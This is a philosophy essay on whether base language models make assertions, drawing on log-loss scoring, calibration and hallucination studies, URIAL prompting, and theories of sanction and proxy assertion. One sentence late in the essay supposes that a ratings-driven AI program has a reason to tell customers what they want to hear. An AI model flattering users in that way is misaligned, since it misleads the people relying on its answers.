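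The answer works for the loudspeaker, because a person or system at the airport assigned the gate and the airport vouches for the announcement. It doesn't work for a base model. The policeman's chain begins with his wife, who knows how she is and said so, but a new sentence the model produces about octopuses may not trace back to anyone who knew the fact and said it. The sentence can still be reliable without being a message from anyone.

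Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, go further and argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify beliefs or actions only if people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong if it covers every way of learning from a machine's text. The crust on a statue justifies the belief that the statue has stood outside, though nobody accepts responsibility for the crust. Similarly, a reader who knows the prompt and has tested the network on similar ones can be justified in believing its sentence that octopuses have three hearts. Sparrow et al.'s claim is much more plausible for a reader who hasn't tested anything and takes the sentence on trust. She could reasonably leave the checking to a zoologist and hold him to what he said, but with a base model she can rely only on evidence she has gathered about the text herself.

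## Is a next-token probability itself a claim?

The network itself outputs a list of probabilities rather than a sentence. If it gives "short" a probability of 70 per cent after "Napoleon was", it might be asserting that 70 per cent of documents that begin with the same text continue with "short", even if nobody is asserting that Napoleon was short. Such forecasts would be the network's own assertions, since it makes one at every token, whoever the simulated speaker is. Training also works by correcting these forecasts.

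### Why training rewards accurate forecasts

The training penalty of −log p is called log loss. The table compares three forecasts for the Napoleon documents, 70 per cent of which continue with "short" and 30 per cent with "average". The losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Forecast for "short" and "average" | Loss if the document has "short" | Loss if it has "average" | Expected loss |
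|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |

The overconfident forecast does worst because its loss is only slightly lower on the 70 per cent of documents that repeat the myth and much higher on the others.

No other forecast beats 0.7. If q is the probability of "short", the expected loss and its slope are:

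L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

L′(q) = −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q)

The slope is zero when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, which gives q = 0.7. The loss falls as q rises to 0.7 and increases beyond it, so the loss is lowest at 0.7. The same holds for any mixture of documents and any number of tokens. The expected loss is the sum of the uncertainty in the documents (here 0.611), which no forecast can remove, and an extra loss for departing from the true mixture (0.154 for the forecast of 0.9).

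A scoring rule for forecasts is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by giving the probabilities they hold. Log loss is proper, and so is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A penalty of 1 − p isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. With the Napoleon documents, its expected value is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when q is 1, so a forecaster who thought "short" 70 per cent likely would do best to claim certainty.

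Training a network with log loss doesn't show that it is sincere. A human forecaster has an opinion and also makes an announcement, and a proper scoring rule rewards her for making the two agree. But log loss compares the network's probabilities only with documents. If the network had an opinion that its probabilities didn't show, and that only experiments on its internal activations could reveal, log loss wouldn't reward the network for disclosing it.

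### Good forecasts and false sentences

Most of the Napoleon documents repeat the myth, so an accurate forecast of them favours it. But a model can produce false sentences even when the documents contain none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this using birthdays. A person's name doesn't indicate when she was born, so a model that hasn't seen her birthday can do no better than spread its probability over the possible dates. If the text so far makes it likely that a date comes next, the model will produce one, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong.

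The number of such gaps depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. If many birthdays appear just once, probably many more never appear. A base model's error rate on facts of this kind should therefore be at least about the share that appear exactly once. If that share is 20 per cent, we should expect errors on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had derived this bound for a simpler setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

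The bound assumes that the network is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn up in text. To avoid the errors, a network would have to either match the source of its training documents exactly, which would take an impractical amount of data, or predict text badly. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never gives a false answer, but it would be terrible at predicting documents, because people seldom write "I don't know" in place of a birthday. A speaker who wanted to assert only what she knew would want to be like this system, but pretraining makes a network less like it.

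The sampled sentence also doesn't report the forecast. If the network spreads its probability for someone's birthday evenly over the year, an accurate report would be that every date is equally likely. But the software draws a single date, such as "30 September", and the reader sees a plain statement with no sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if the model knew it, and in three attempts got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because he was born in autumn. The version they used is a post-trained chatbot, but a base model's text is sampled in the same way.

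A weather forecaster who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain could roll a ten-sided die and announce "It will rain" on a 1, 2 or 3, and "It will stay dry" otherwise. Over a year of such days, she would announce rain about as often as it fell. But her listeners couldn't learn what she thinks from any single announcement, and on most of the days when she announced rain, it would stay dry.

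The person running the software can also change the odds of the draw. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1 the software draws "short" 70 per cent of the time. At T = 0.5 this rises to about 84 per cent, and at T = 2 it falls to about 60 per cent. The network's computation is the same in all three cases.

### What the calibration experiments found

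A set of probabilities is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers given a probability of 80 per cent are right, and likewise for every other probability. Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

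Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all without post-training. They gave each model a question with lettered options, followed by "Answer:", and recorded the probability of each letter. To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into ten groups of equal size, compared the average probability in each group with the share that were correct, and averaged the differences. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. Calibration usually improved with model size, and also when the prompt included worked examples.

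The results got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. A model can rank three named presidents by their relative plausibility alone, but it has to judge that each of them is wrong to choose "none of the above".

Kadavath and colleagues also asked models whether answers the models had produced were true or false. Without examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50 per cent. With examples it became fairly reliable. The researchers note that a language model generally has no explicit way to tell tokens it produced from tokens that someone else typed. The model was therefore assessing an answer in a document rather than reconsidering its own claim as a speaker would.

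Post-training tends to make models less well calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts as evidence that the pretrained version was well calibrated and the later one less so. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same with an assistant trained from their own models, although setting the temperature to 2.5 largely restored calibration on three tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 95 per cent to about 76 per cent.

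When the options are lettered, a single token is the whole answer. In ordinary text, the probability of an answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question at T = 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's confidence is 0.7, and it is calibrated if its most common answer is right for 70 per cent of the questions on which it has that confidence.

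They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered straight away, whether in a word or in a full sentence. Many post-trained models weren't, and they were typically overconfident. One comparison used three versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example dialogues, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences, using an objective that is not a proper scoring rule.

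Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, Nakkiran and colleagues found that small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones. The different formats may explain the disagreement, since a small model's probabilities might roughly reflect how uncertain an answer is even if the model has trouble matching answers to letters.

They attribute the good results to training on log loss, which should remove any miscalibration that is easy to correct. Suppose a network gives its top answer a probability of 70 per cent on many questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them. Lowering the probability of all such answers would reduce its loss, so training should already have done this if the adjustment is easy to learn. It is easy to learn only if the network can tell from the question alone how its answers are likely to be distributed. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems,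 they usually could not do this and were poorly calibrated. On school-level problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but made up well under 100 per cent of the samples, so the models were underconfident.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses this property of a base model to correct the confidence of a post-trained one. It warns that calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

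These experiments compare the forecasts with correct answers, but the results are consistent with the claim that the forecasts are about documents. A prompt made of exam questions, often with several correctly answered examples, resembles a document in which the next answer is also correct, so forecasting the text is nearly the same as forecasting the truth. The experiments show that base models forecast this useful kind of document well. If the examples were all popular mistakes, a good forecaster of text should predict another mistake, and its probabilities would stop matching the truth while still matching the documents.

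### From probabilities to degrees of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain is 70 per cent confident that it will rain. *Are language models rational?* proposes a way to derive credences from token probabilities, the Minimal Assent Connection. To find a model's credence in p, we give it the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the continuations that assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more". Call this total as(p), and let ds(p) be the total for continuations that dissent. Then:

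cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)]

For example, if assent to "Octopuses have three hearts" gets a probability of 0.42 and dissent gets 0.18, the credence is 0.42/0.60, or 0.7. The remaining 0.40 covers continuations that don't answer the question, which the formula leaves out. Researchers can approximate assent and dissent using just "yes" and "no".

A base model may well continue a question with another question. If it assigned 0.007 to assent and 0.003 to dissent, the formula would again give 0.7, even though 99 per cent of the probability would be on text that doesn't answer the question. It seems odd to call the model fairly confident on the basis of the remaining 1 per cent.

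Keeling and Street (2024) reject a principle of the same form in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. The principle counts "yes" and "no" but not "triangle" because only the first two express an attitude to the proposition. But "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" express attitudes too. If "yes" has a probability of 70 per cent and "probably" has 12 per cent, it is unclear how to combine them, because "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence and the 12 per cent would be another.

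*Are language models rational?* handles some of these cases by treating "I am quite sure that p" as assent to p plus a comment on the speaker's own state. It leaves such phrases out so that one can check whether the comment fits the credence. This is reasonable for "quite sure", but a model that answers "perhaps" hasn't assented to anything the comment could be about.

Models can also give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and Keeling and Street see no principled way to choose between them. Counting sampled answers raises a similar problem, because even if a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 runs, that number depends on the temperature and the sampling method. Keeling and Street suggest that T = 1, with no tokens excluded, is the least arbitrary choice, since it preserves the probabilities learned in training.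 But they find no account of why a model's credence, if it has one, should show up in those frequencies. They conclude that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and that the usual methods may fail to measure them even if they do.

*Are language models rational?* holds that purely pretrained models don't in general have beliefs, which is a more basic obstacle for base models. A false belief is defective, but imagining that you're a head chef isn't defective just because you work in an office. Pretraining makes the training text, rather than the truth, the standard for the network's internal states, so they aren't defective merely for being false. The formula still produces a number for these models, but the number doesn't measure the strength of a belief.

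The proposal that the network asserts its forecasts avoids many of these difficulties. Keeling and Street's main problem is how to get from tokens to propositions about directors or octopuses, but a forecast that "short" comes next is already about a token. They grant that if people attributed confidence to language models only about which token comes next, those attributions could be shorthand for the probabilities. In that case, the attributions would only restate the probabilities, and we would still need a reason to think that the network asserts them.

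### The weather model and the forecaster

Suppose a weather model calculates a 0.7 probability of rain in Leeds tomorrow and saves the number in a file. That evening a forecaster reads the file and says on the radio that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain.

A forecaster who takes a 70 per cent chance of rain from a weather model's output file and announces it has made an assertion. One dry day wouldn't prove her wrong, but if it rained on only 40 per cent of the days for which she announced 70, listeners could fairly complain. She couldn't excuse herself by saying that the number was in the file, because she decided to rely on it. If she had known that the model overestimates the chance of rain in westerly winds, she could have announced 50 per cent instead.

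Saving the number in the file is not an assertion. If she never opens the file, nobody has told anyone that it will probably rain, even though the number is about the weather and may be excellent evidence. If the weather office publishes the numbers automatically, the office becomes answerable for them, much as the airport is for its loudspeaker announcements. The calculation is the same in both cases, so whether there is an assertion depends on whether someone puts the number forward.

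A next-token probability is like the number in the file. Ordinarily nobody even reads it, because it goes straight to the sampling software.

The best argument for treating the network's forecasts as claims appeals to their function. Butlin and Viebahn deny that a base model's sentences have a descriptive function, because pretraining favours probable text over true text. This objection doesn't apply to the forecasts, because log loss favours them for matching the documents. Describing how text continues is therefore arguably their function, and in this respect they come closer to assertion than any sentence the model produces.

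But a fuel gauge also has the function of matching something, and it doesn't assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn therefore also require sanctions, and log loss isn't a sanction in their sense, because it changes the network's weights, as a mechanic might adjust a gauge, but the network loses no credibility with anyone. On theories that say assertion aims at true beliefs in hearers, the forecasts aren't assertions either, since they have no hearers.

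It is also unclear what the forecasts are about after training. During training, a forecast can be good or bad because a real document supplies the next token. When someone uses the model to write, the next token is whatever the software draws. At temperature 1, it draws "short" with a probability of exactly 0.7 because the network gave it 0.7, so the number can't be wrong as a forecast of the continuation. One could still treat it as a forecast of how people's documents would continue from there, which could be wrong. But nobody checks the number against such a document, and if it is badly off, the network will compute the same number for the same text next time.

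A person can turn one of these numbers into a claim. A historian studying how widespread the myth is could run the network on the sentence about Napoleon, read the 0.7 and write in an article that about 70 per cent of such texts call him short. She should then be able to defend the figure to her readers, including with evidence that the network predicts such texts well.

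## What would have to change for assertion to begin?

Suppose a climber asks a base model at what temperature water boils at the top of Mount Everest, with no other text in the prompt. The model may not give the answer, which is about 70°C. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models tend to respond to a bare question by repeating it, adding more questions, supplying some background, or answering it in an unhelpful way.

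Suppose a base model produces the sentence "Water boils at about 70°C at the top of Everest". On most theories of assertion, nobody has asserted this. The same sentence might become an assertion if people changed the prompt, the training, the data, the consequences of a mistake, or the way they use the output.

### A better prompt

The easiest change is to reword the prompt and leave the network as it is. For example, a climber can put her question under the heading "Query" and add an empty heading, "Answer", below it. An answer is then the most likely continuation.

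Lin and colleagues tested how much prompting can achieve with a method they call URIAL. Their prompt is 1,011 tokens, or about 670 words. It describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, and then gives three sample questions with answers. One question is about renewable energy, and another is about how a detective can lawfully get a confession. The third comes from someone who wants to torture a friend for stealing money, and the sample answer is a refusal. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening and a closing remark. The user's question goes at the end.

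Lin and colleagues tested three base models on 1,000 instructions, 800 of them ordinary and 200 malicious or designed to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200 for safety. The table gives the average scores. The "bare template" only marks where the instruction ends and the answer begins. They give no score for Mistral with this template.

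| Base model | With a bare template | With the URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The prompt improved the models' factual accuracy as well as their style. For the largest model, it raised the factuality score from 3.78 to 4.65, slightly above the post-trained version's 4.54. With the prompt, the base Mistral model produced the correct answer that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the post-trained version's answer was that it had not. A language model assigned the scores, which is a reason for some caution, but people who compared pairs of answers agreed with the automatic judgements 87.8 per cent of the time.

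*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later reported less favourable results for URIAL on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a second request follows the first. On the first request, the prompted base models did fairly well but fell short of their post-trained versions, except for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which Lin and colleagues had also used. They did much worse on the second request, which the paper suggests is because each sample dialogue in the prompt contains only one exchange. This weakness matters for assertion because people usually find out whether a speaker stands by a claim by asking a follow-up question, such as "Are you sure?"

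Lin and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. They had the chat version answer the 1,000 instructions, always picking its most probable token. At each step, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat version's choice. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7 per cent of cases and in its top three in 92.2 per cent. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank". The comparison makes the base model look more like the chat version than it is, because the base model always had the chat version's earlier words to continue from, and an answer is likely to follow an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The".

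These results support an argument from parity. If a post-trained model asserts that water boils at about 70°C on Everest, and a prompted base model produces the same sentence and then defends it in much the same way, it seems arbitrary to say that only one of them has made an assertion. Anyone who judges by behaviour alone should probably accept this argument, at least for short conversations.

But the prompt has only changed which speaker the network simulates. To a base model, "You are a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" is the opening of a document. If the climber replaced it with a description of an assistant who is always confidently wrong, and changed the sample answers to match, the network would probably produce "100°C" just as fluently. A post-trained model can also play a confidently wrong assistant when a user asks for one, but it has a default character, whereas a base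 model plays whatever character the document suggests. So prompting makes the simulated assistant defend and withdraw claims, as the commitment theory requires of speakers, but gives the network no claims of its own.

### Base models that have already met the assistant

Many recent base models lean somewhat towards the assistant even without such a prompt. Lin and colleagues note that the three models they used, all from 2023, had not been trained on instructions. Developers now often add a stage called mid-training between the main pretraining run and post-training. *Position* (2025), which criticises the use of base models to study reasoning, defines a base model as one that has only been pretrained, but counts mid-training as part of pretraining. A model can therefore go through mid-training and still be called "base".

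*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models are trained on instruction data at this stage, and that even a small share of it can make a model much better at following complex instructions. One of its examples is LongCat-Flash-Thinking (September 2025), whose developers list instruction following among their aims for mid-training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned the groundwork for step-by-step reasoning during pretraining and mid-training. Its developers did not introduce the chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates a user's words from the assistant's, until supervised fine-tuning.

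According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), developers mid-train coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next on hundreds of billions of tokens, including long records of software agents at work. The paper also reports that developers rarely explain how they built or filtered this data.

This makes experiments on recent base models harder to interpret. If one of them answers the climber's question without a special prompt, it may be because its training documents included thousands of examples of assistants answering questions, and not because predicting ordinary text produces a speaker.

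Mid-training on dialogues doesn't itself create a speaker either. The network still learns to predict documents, and the assistant is now a more common character in them. But developers choose which dialogues to include, and if they keep only those in which the assistant answers correctly, truth starts to influence what the network learns.

### Training for correct answers

Butlin and Viebahn deny that a base model's outputs have a descriptive function, but they allow that models may gain one from fine-tuning for "correctness" or for "groundedness", which roughly means being supported by a source. Suppose developers ask a network thousands of questions, check its answers against reliable references, and adjust it to make correct answers more probable. Even if web pages most often give water's boiling point as "100°C", this training would push the network away from giving that answer for Everest,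 because it is false there. The truth of "about 70°C" would then help explain why the network produces it.

Much depends on who or what checks the answers. *Position* describes preference training as making outputs desirable in people's judgement, by criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. A rater who thinks water boils at 100°C everywhere will reward that wrong answer if it sounds sensible. If enough raters do this, the outputs acquire the function of convincing raters. Training for groundedness has a similar weakness, since an answer can match a source that is wrong.

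In the token comparison, Lin and colleagues found that the words carrying factual content were mostly ones that the base model already ranked first. Later training can still give such words a function, because selection can give something a function by keeping it as it is. Natural selection still favours hearts that pump well, though hearts have pumped for hundreds of millions of years. Likewise, even if a base model already favours "70" after the climber's question, training for correctness can give that answer a descriptive function, provided that the training would have corrected a false one. Lin and colleagues' results don't show whether Llama 2's training would have done so, only that most of the changes it made were to style.

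After such training, the probability of "70" is no longer simply a forecast of what people write, and it is often a worse guide to how likely the answer is to be right. But the sentence now comes close to counting as an assertion under the theories of Peter Graham and of Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, which define assertion by its function. That leaves Butlin and Viebahn's other requirement, that people can sanction the speaker.

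### A thermometer with a feedback button

If the climber's guide tells her that water boils at 100°C on the summit, she will trust him less afterwards, and he may lose clients. Butlin and Viebahn think that only something open to this kind of sanction can make assertions. As Williams and Bayne summarise their view, sanction has three conditions:

- The people who deal with a speaker keep track of its credibility.
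- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

The climber can keep track of a model's credibility as easily as the guide's. Butlin and Viebahn also think some chatbots may have the required sensitivity, because developers trained them on people's judgements of their answers.

This sensitivity is limited, since it comes from people who rated answers before the model's release. When the climber complains, the model may produce an apology, but her complaint doesn't usually change its weights, and it may give the same wrong answer in a new conversation. The developers might use her complaint to train the next version, but that would leave the model that answered her unchanged.

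Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its credibility, and it responds when they do, yet it still doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 19°C. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that a speaker must also have interests that can suffer when it loses credibility. They don't define interests, but suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings to have them. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

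The thermometer is weak evidence for this conclusion because it lacks much more than interests. Williams and Bayne point out that it can't defend or explain its readings, doesn't switch between kinds of speech, and doesn't understand its output in any robust sense. They think that if an engineer added all these abilities, it would be less obvious that the device was nowhere near making assertions. To isolate the role of interests, we need cases that differ in interests and in little else.

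Butlin and Viebahn require only that a speaker be capable of suffering a sanction, so people who have nothing to lose in a particular conversation are not counterexamples. A passenger on a night train who tells the others in his compartment that the next station is Graz still asserts something, even though he will never see them again. His credibility with them may not matter to him, but he has interests, and a loss of credibility could harm him elsewhere.

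Companies are a harder case because they seem to make assertions but aren't conscious. A manufacturer that announces that its stove works at 8,000 metres, for example, loses customers if the stove fails. Butlin and Viebahn could say that only the company's employees and owners have interests, and that the assertion is really theirs. Or they could say that the company has interests of its own, which would mean that interests don't require consciousness. On this view, the company has interests because it is organized to keep its customers, and apologizes, recalls stoves and changes suppliers to do so.

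A program could answer questions for a fee, pay for its own computers out of its earnings, keep a record of its ratings, and plan ahead to protect them. Losing credibility would hinder what the program is organized to achieve, whether or not it feels anything. If the program must also be conscious to have interests, then two programs could give the same answers, defend them equally well and work equally hard to keep their customers' trust, yet only the conscious one would be making assertions. That is hard to accept if the purpose of sanctions is to give speakers a reason to be careful, since the threat of losing customers would affect both programs in the same way.

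It therefore seems better to require goals that a loss of credibility would frustrate than to require consciousness. A base model still fails this version of the test, because pretraining gives us no reason to think the network pursues any goal across documents, let alone one that depends on readers' trust. Some post-trained systems might pass, but that wouldn't make them truthful, since a program that needs good ratings also has a reason to tell customers what they want to hear.

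### Speaking for somebody else

The climber may not mind whether the network has interests if somebody else is responsible for its answers. In a proxy assertion, one party asserts something through the words of another. Williams and Bayne credit Philip Nickel (2013) with first applying this idea to machines. Nickel imagines a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says in the shop. Nickel holds that ultimate responsibility for a machine's speech similarly lies with people or companies, or else with nobody.

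Green and Michel (2022) give the example of an AI system that issues traffic fines for a police department. The department implicitly endorses what the system produces, so the fines are the department's speech acts. Arora (2024) goes further and counts talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions.

Suppose a mountaineering club puts a language model on its website and promises to stand behind every answer. If a climber reads there that water boils at about 70°C on Everest, she can treat this as the club's own claim and complain to the club if it is wrong. The network itself doesn't have to change. A base model with the URIAL prompt would be enough, though the club would be unwise to rely on one.

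Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with chatbots have no principal whose assertion the machine passes on. The father had decided to buy flour before his daughter spoke, but when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about Everest, nobody has decided on the answer, and usually nobody has promised to stand behind it. Someone who runs a downloaded base model at home is even less likely to find a principal, unless she is the principal herself.

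Butlin and Viebahn have a further objection, which applies even to the club. They distinguish a proxy who reads out a script, and so only passes on the principal's assertion, from one who has some freedom in what to say. The freer proxy, such as an experienced spokesman, makes his own assertions about what the principal believes, so he needs the same mental capacities as any other speaker and can be sanctioned himself. If chatbots are like the spokesman, calling them proxies doesn't remove the doubt about whether they can assert. Williams and Bayne add that comparing them to the script reader leaves out how much more they do than pass on words.

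The club's model doesn't fit either description, since nobody wrote its answers in advance and it needn't represent what the club believes. A blank cheque may be a better comparison, since the signer can end up owing an amount that she never thought of and someone else filled in. The club could likewise make itself answerable for sentences that none of its members has read. This may be enough for the club to assert them on a commitment theory like Robert Brandom's. But other theories require a belief or an intention about the particular claim, and perhaps nobody at the club has ever wondered how hot boiling water is on Everest. On those theories, the club would then have guaranteed the sentence without asserting it.

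Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that a human principal can't always take over a machine's commitments, even when a company is clearly involved. He imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, which Amazon sells as a product that may need a year to adapt to its owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six, but comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault, because the device is still learning. Löhr thinks it would be a mistake to blame Amazon, because it didn't control what the device did and couldn't have predicted it.

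Löhr calls the result a "speech act responsibility gap". A responsibility gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible but can't find anyone who fits. After a crash with a self-driving car, the whole community can ask who was at fault, but someone who makes an assertion or a promise is normally answerable to the person who heard it. If Alexa tells its owner that the sun is shining and it isn't, the owner is the one with a complaint, and nobody seems to owe her an answer. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do.

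The argument depends heavily on the device still learning. A downloaded base model doesn't learn unless its owner trains it further, so that excuse isn't available, although the model's output is still hard to predict. Amazon also chose to sell a device that says "I promise" when it could have sold one that says "I'll try". Amazon might be answerable for that choice even if it couldn't have foreseen the cold food. And under the alternative that Löhr rejects, we can still say that a machine displays or generates a sentence. He may be right that users can't help treating a chatbot as if it owed them something, but that doesn't show that it has made a promise, since people also shout at printers.

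### Separating "someone wrote it" from "it is true"

None of these changes alters how a base model learns from text. Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, argues that training a network only on true sentences wouldn't guarantee true outputs. A network might learn from "The Danube flows through Vienna" and "The Seine flows through Paris", and then produce "The Seine flows through Vienna". The new sentence closely resembles the true ones but doesn't mean the same as either of them.

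Bouyamourn's proof is short. Let C be the training text, P the prompt, and V an assignment of truth or falsity to every possible state of the world. A language model estimates how probable a sentence x is from C and P alone, so adding V makes no difference:

f(x | C, P, V) = f(x | C, P)

Any sentence the model produces that could be either true or false is true in one possible world and false in another. If C and P are the same in both worlds, the model gives the same output in both, and nothing in the procedure rules out that the real world is the one where the sentence is false.

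The proof shows that the model's output isn't guaranteed to be true, but not that truth has no influence on it. The proof keeps the text fixed while changing the world, whereas different facts would usually have led people to write different text, as with the octopuses' hearts.

To get a guarantee, Bouyamourn proposes a method called Learn-Babble-Prune, in which a language model produces candidate sentences and the system discards any that don't paraphrase a claim for which it has evidence. The evidence could be documents or sensor readings. If it came from a thermometer in a pot on the summit, the system would keep "about 70°C" and discard "100°C". The outputs of the whole system would plausibly have a descriptive function, although its language model could still be an ordinary base model. Bouyamourn notes that the results are only as accurate as the evidence.

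In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a more ambitious change, a design they call Scientist AI. While a base model treats a web page claiming that p as a string of tokens to predict, Scientist AI would treat the page as evidence that somebody wrote that p, and would separately estimate the probability that p is true.

An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose the training text contains 40 forum posts that say water boils at 100°C on Everest, and three reports by expeditions that measured about 70°C. A base model continuing a typical page on the subject would favour "100°C", which appears in 40 of the 43 documents. A system that separates the two questions would ask how likely people were to write each document if the true figure were about 70°C, and how likely if it were 100°C. The forum members are repeating what they learned at school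 and would have written the same thing in either case, so their posts are no evidence. Suppose each expedition was 20 times as likely to report about 70°C if that was the true figure. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds in favour of 70°C by

20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000

Even if the system started with odds of 10 to 1 against 70°C, it would end with odds of 800 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 99.9 per cent. If two of the expeditions had copied the third's figure, the odds would be only 2 to 1 in favour, or about 67 per cent.

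The system would have to know why people wrote what they did, which is difficult because web pages don't have labels showing whether an author measured something, copied it or made it up. The system would have to work out which sources are reliable and which claims are true at the same time, using each to judge the other, and it could be wrong about both.

If this worked, it would remove one of the main reasons for denying that base models assert anything. The system's estimate of the boiling point would stay the same whether it was continuing an encyclopedia or a quiz of common mistakes. But Bengio and his co-authors want a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, because they think this would be safer. Such a system would have no goals that a loss of credibility could frustrate, so it would fail Butlin and Viebahn's test for assertion. It would be an unusually good indicator,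 and if its operators published its conclusions as their own, the operators would be making the assertions.

### Can something partly assert?

So far, each change has supplied only some of what theories of assertion require. Williams and Bayne think we should expect this, because children learn to assert gradually. When asked what she did today, a toddler might say "zoo!" She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. But it is doubtful that she fully understands her words, can think about what her listener believes, or grasps the rules that bind speakers. Williams and Bayne call her word a proto-assertion, and think current chatbots' outputs are proto-assertions too.

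They argue that many of the abilities chatbots are supposed to lack come in degrees. A chatbot might partly understand "red" from how people use the word, as a blind person can. They also see possible traces of intention in experiments by Todd and colleagues (2023), who found internal states in language models that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by intervening on these states. Evidence about whether networks represent truth similarly bears on whether they have beliefs.

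Green and Michel say that asserting, promising and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions", and doubt that it makes sense to perform a speech act to some degree. This is most convincing for bets. If a man says "You're on" to a friend's bet and her horse wins, he either owes her the money or he doesn't, and saying that he half made the bet wouldn't settle which.

The two views can be reconciled, because the abilities a speaker needs can develop gradually even if each utterance either is an assertion or isn't. A country can set an exact age at which people may sign contracts, although nobody's judgement matures overnight. No law sets such a threshold for assertion, so it may be unclear whether some utterances are assertions. "Proto-assertion" is a useful name for these cases, as long as it doesn't suggest that they are all alike.

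The toddler has interests and wants her listener to know about the zoo but can hardly defend what she says, whereas the chatbot can defend its answer about Everest at length but probably has nothing to lose. Williams and Bayne acknowledge these differences and think it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion. They don't say how much each feature counts, so their account is little help in judging systems that have a great deal of one feature and none of another.

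In the URIAL experiment, a base model given a prompt with three sample dialogues produces text in which a speaker answers, explains and apologises. If these features are enough for proto-assertion, one prompt could turn a base model into a proto-asserter and another could turn it back. Williams and Bayne make their claim about chatbots rather than base models. To apply it to base models, they would have to say when a feature belongs to the network and when it belongs only to the character in the text.

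In a September 2025 talk, *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, the University of Potsdam computational linguist David Schlangen compares human assertion with the machine version, which he calls assertion′ (assertion prime). Both can change what a hearer believes, but only human assertion entitles the hearer to the belief. This is because a human speaker is committed to what she asserts and will face consequences if she had no good reason for it, whereas nobody can impose such consequences on a machine.

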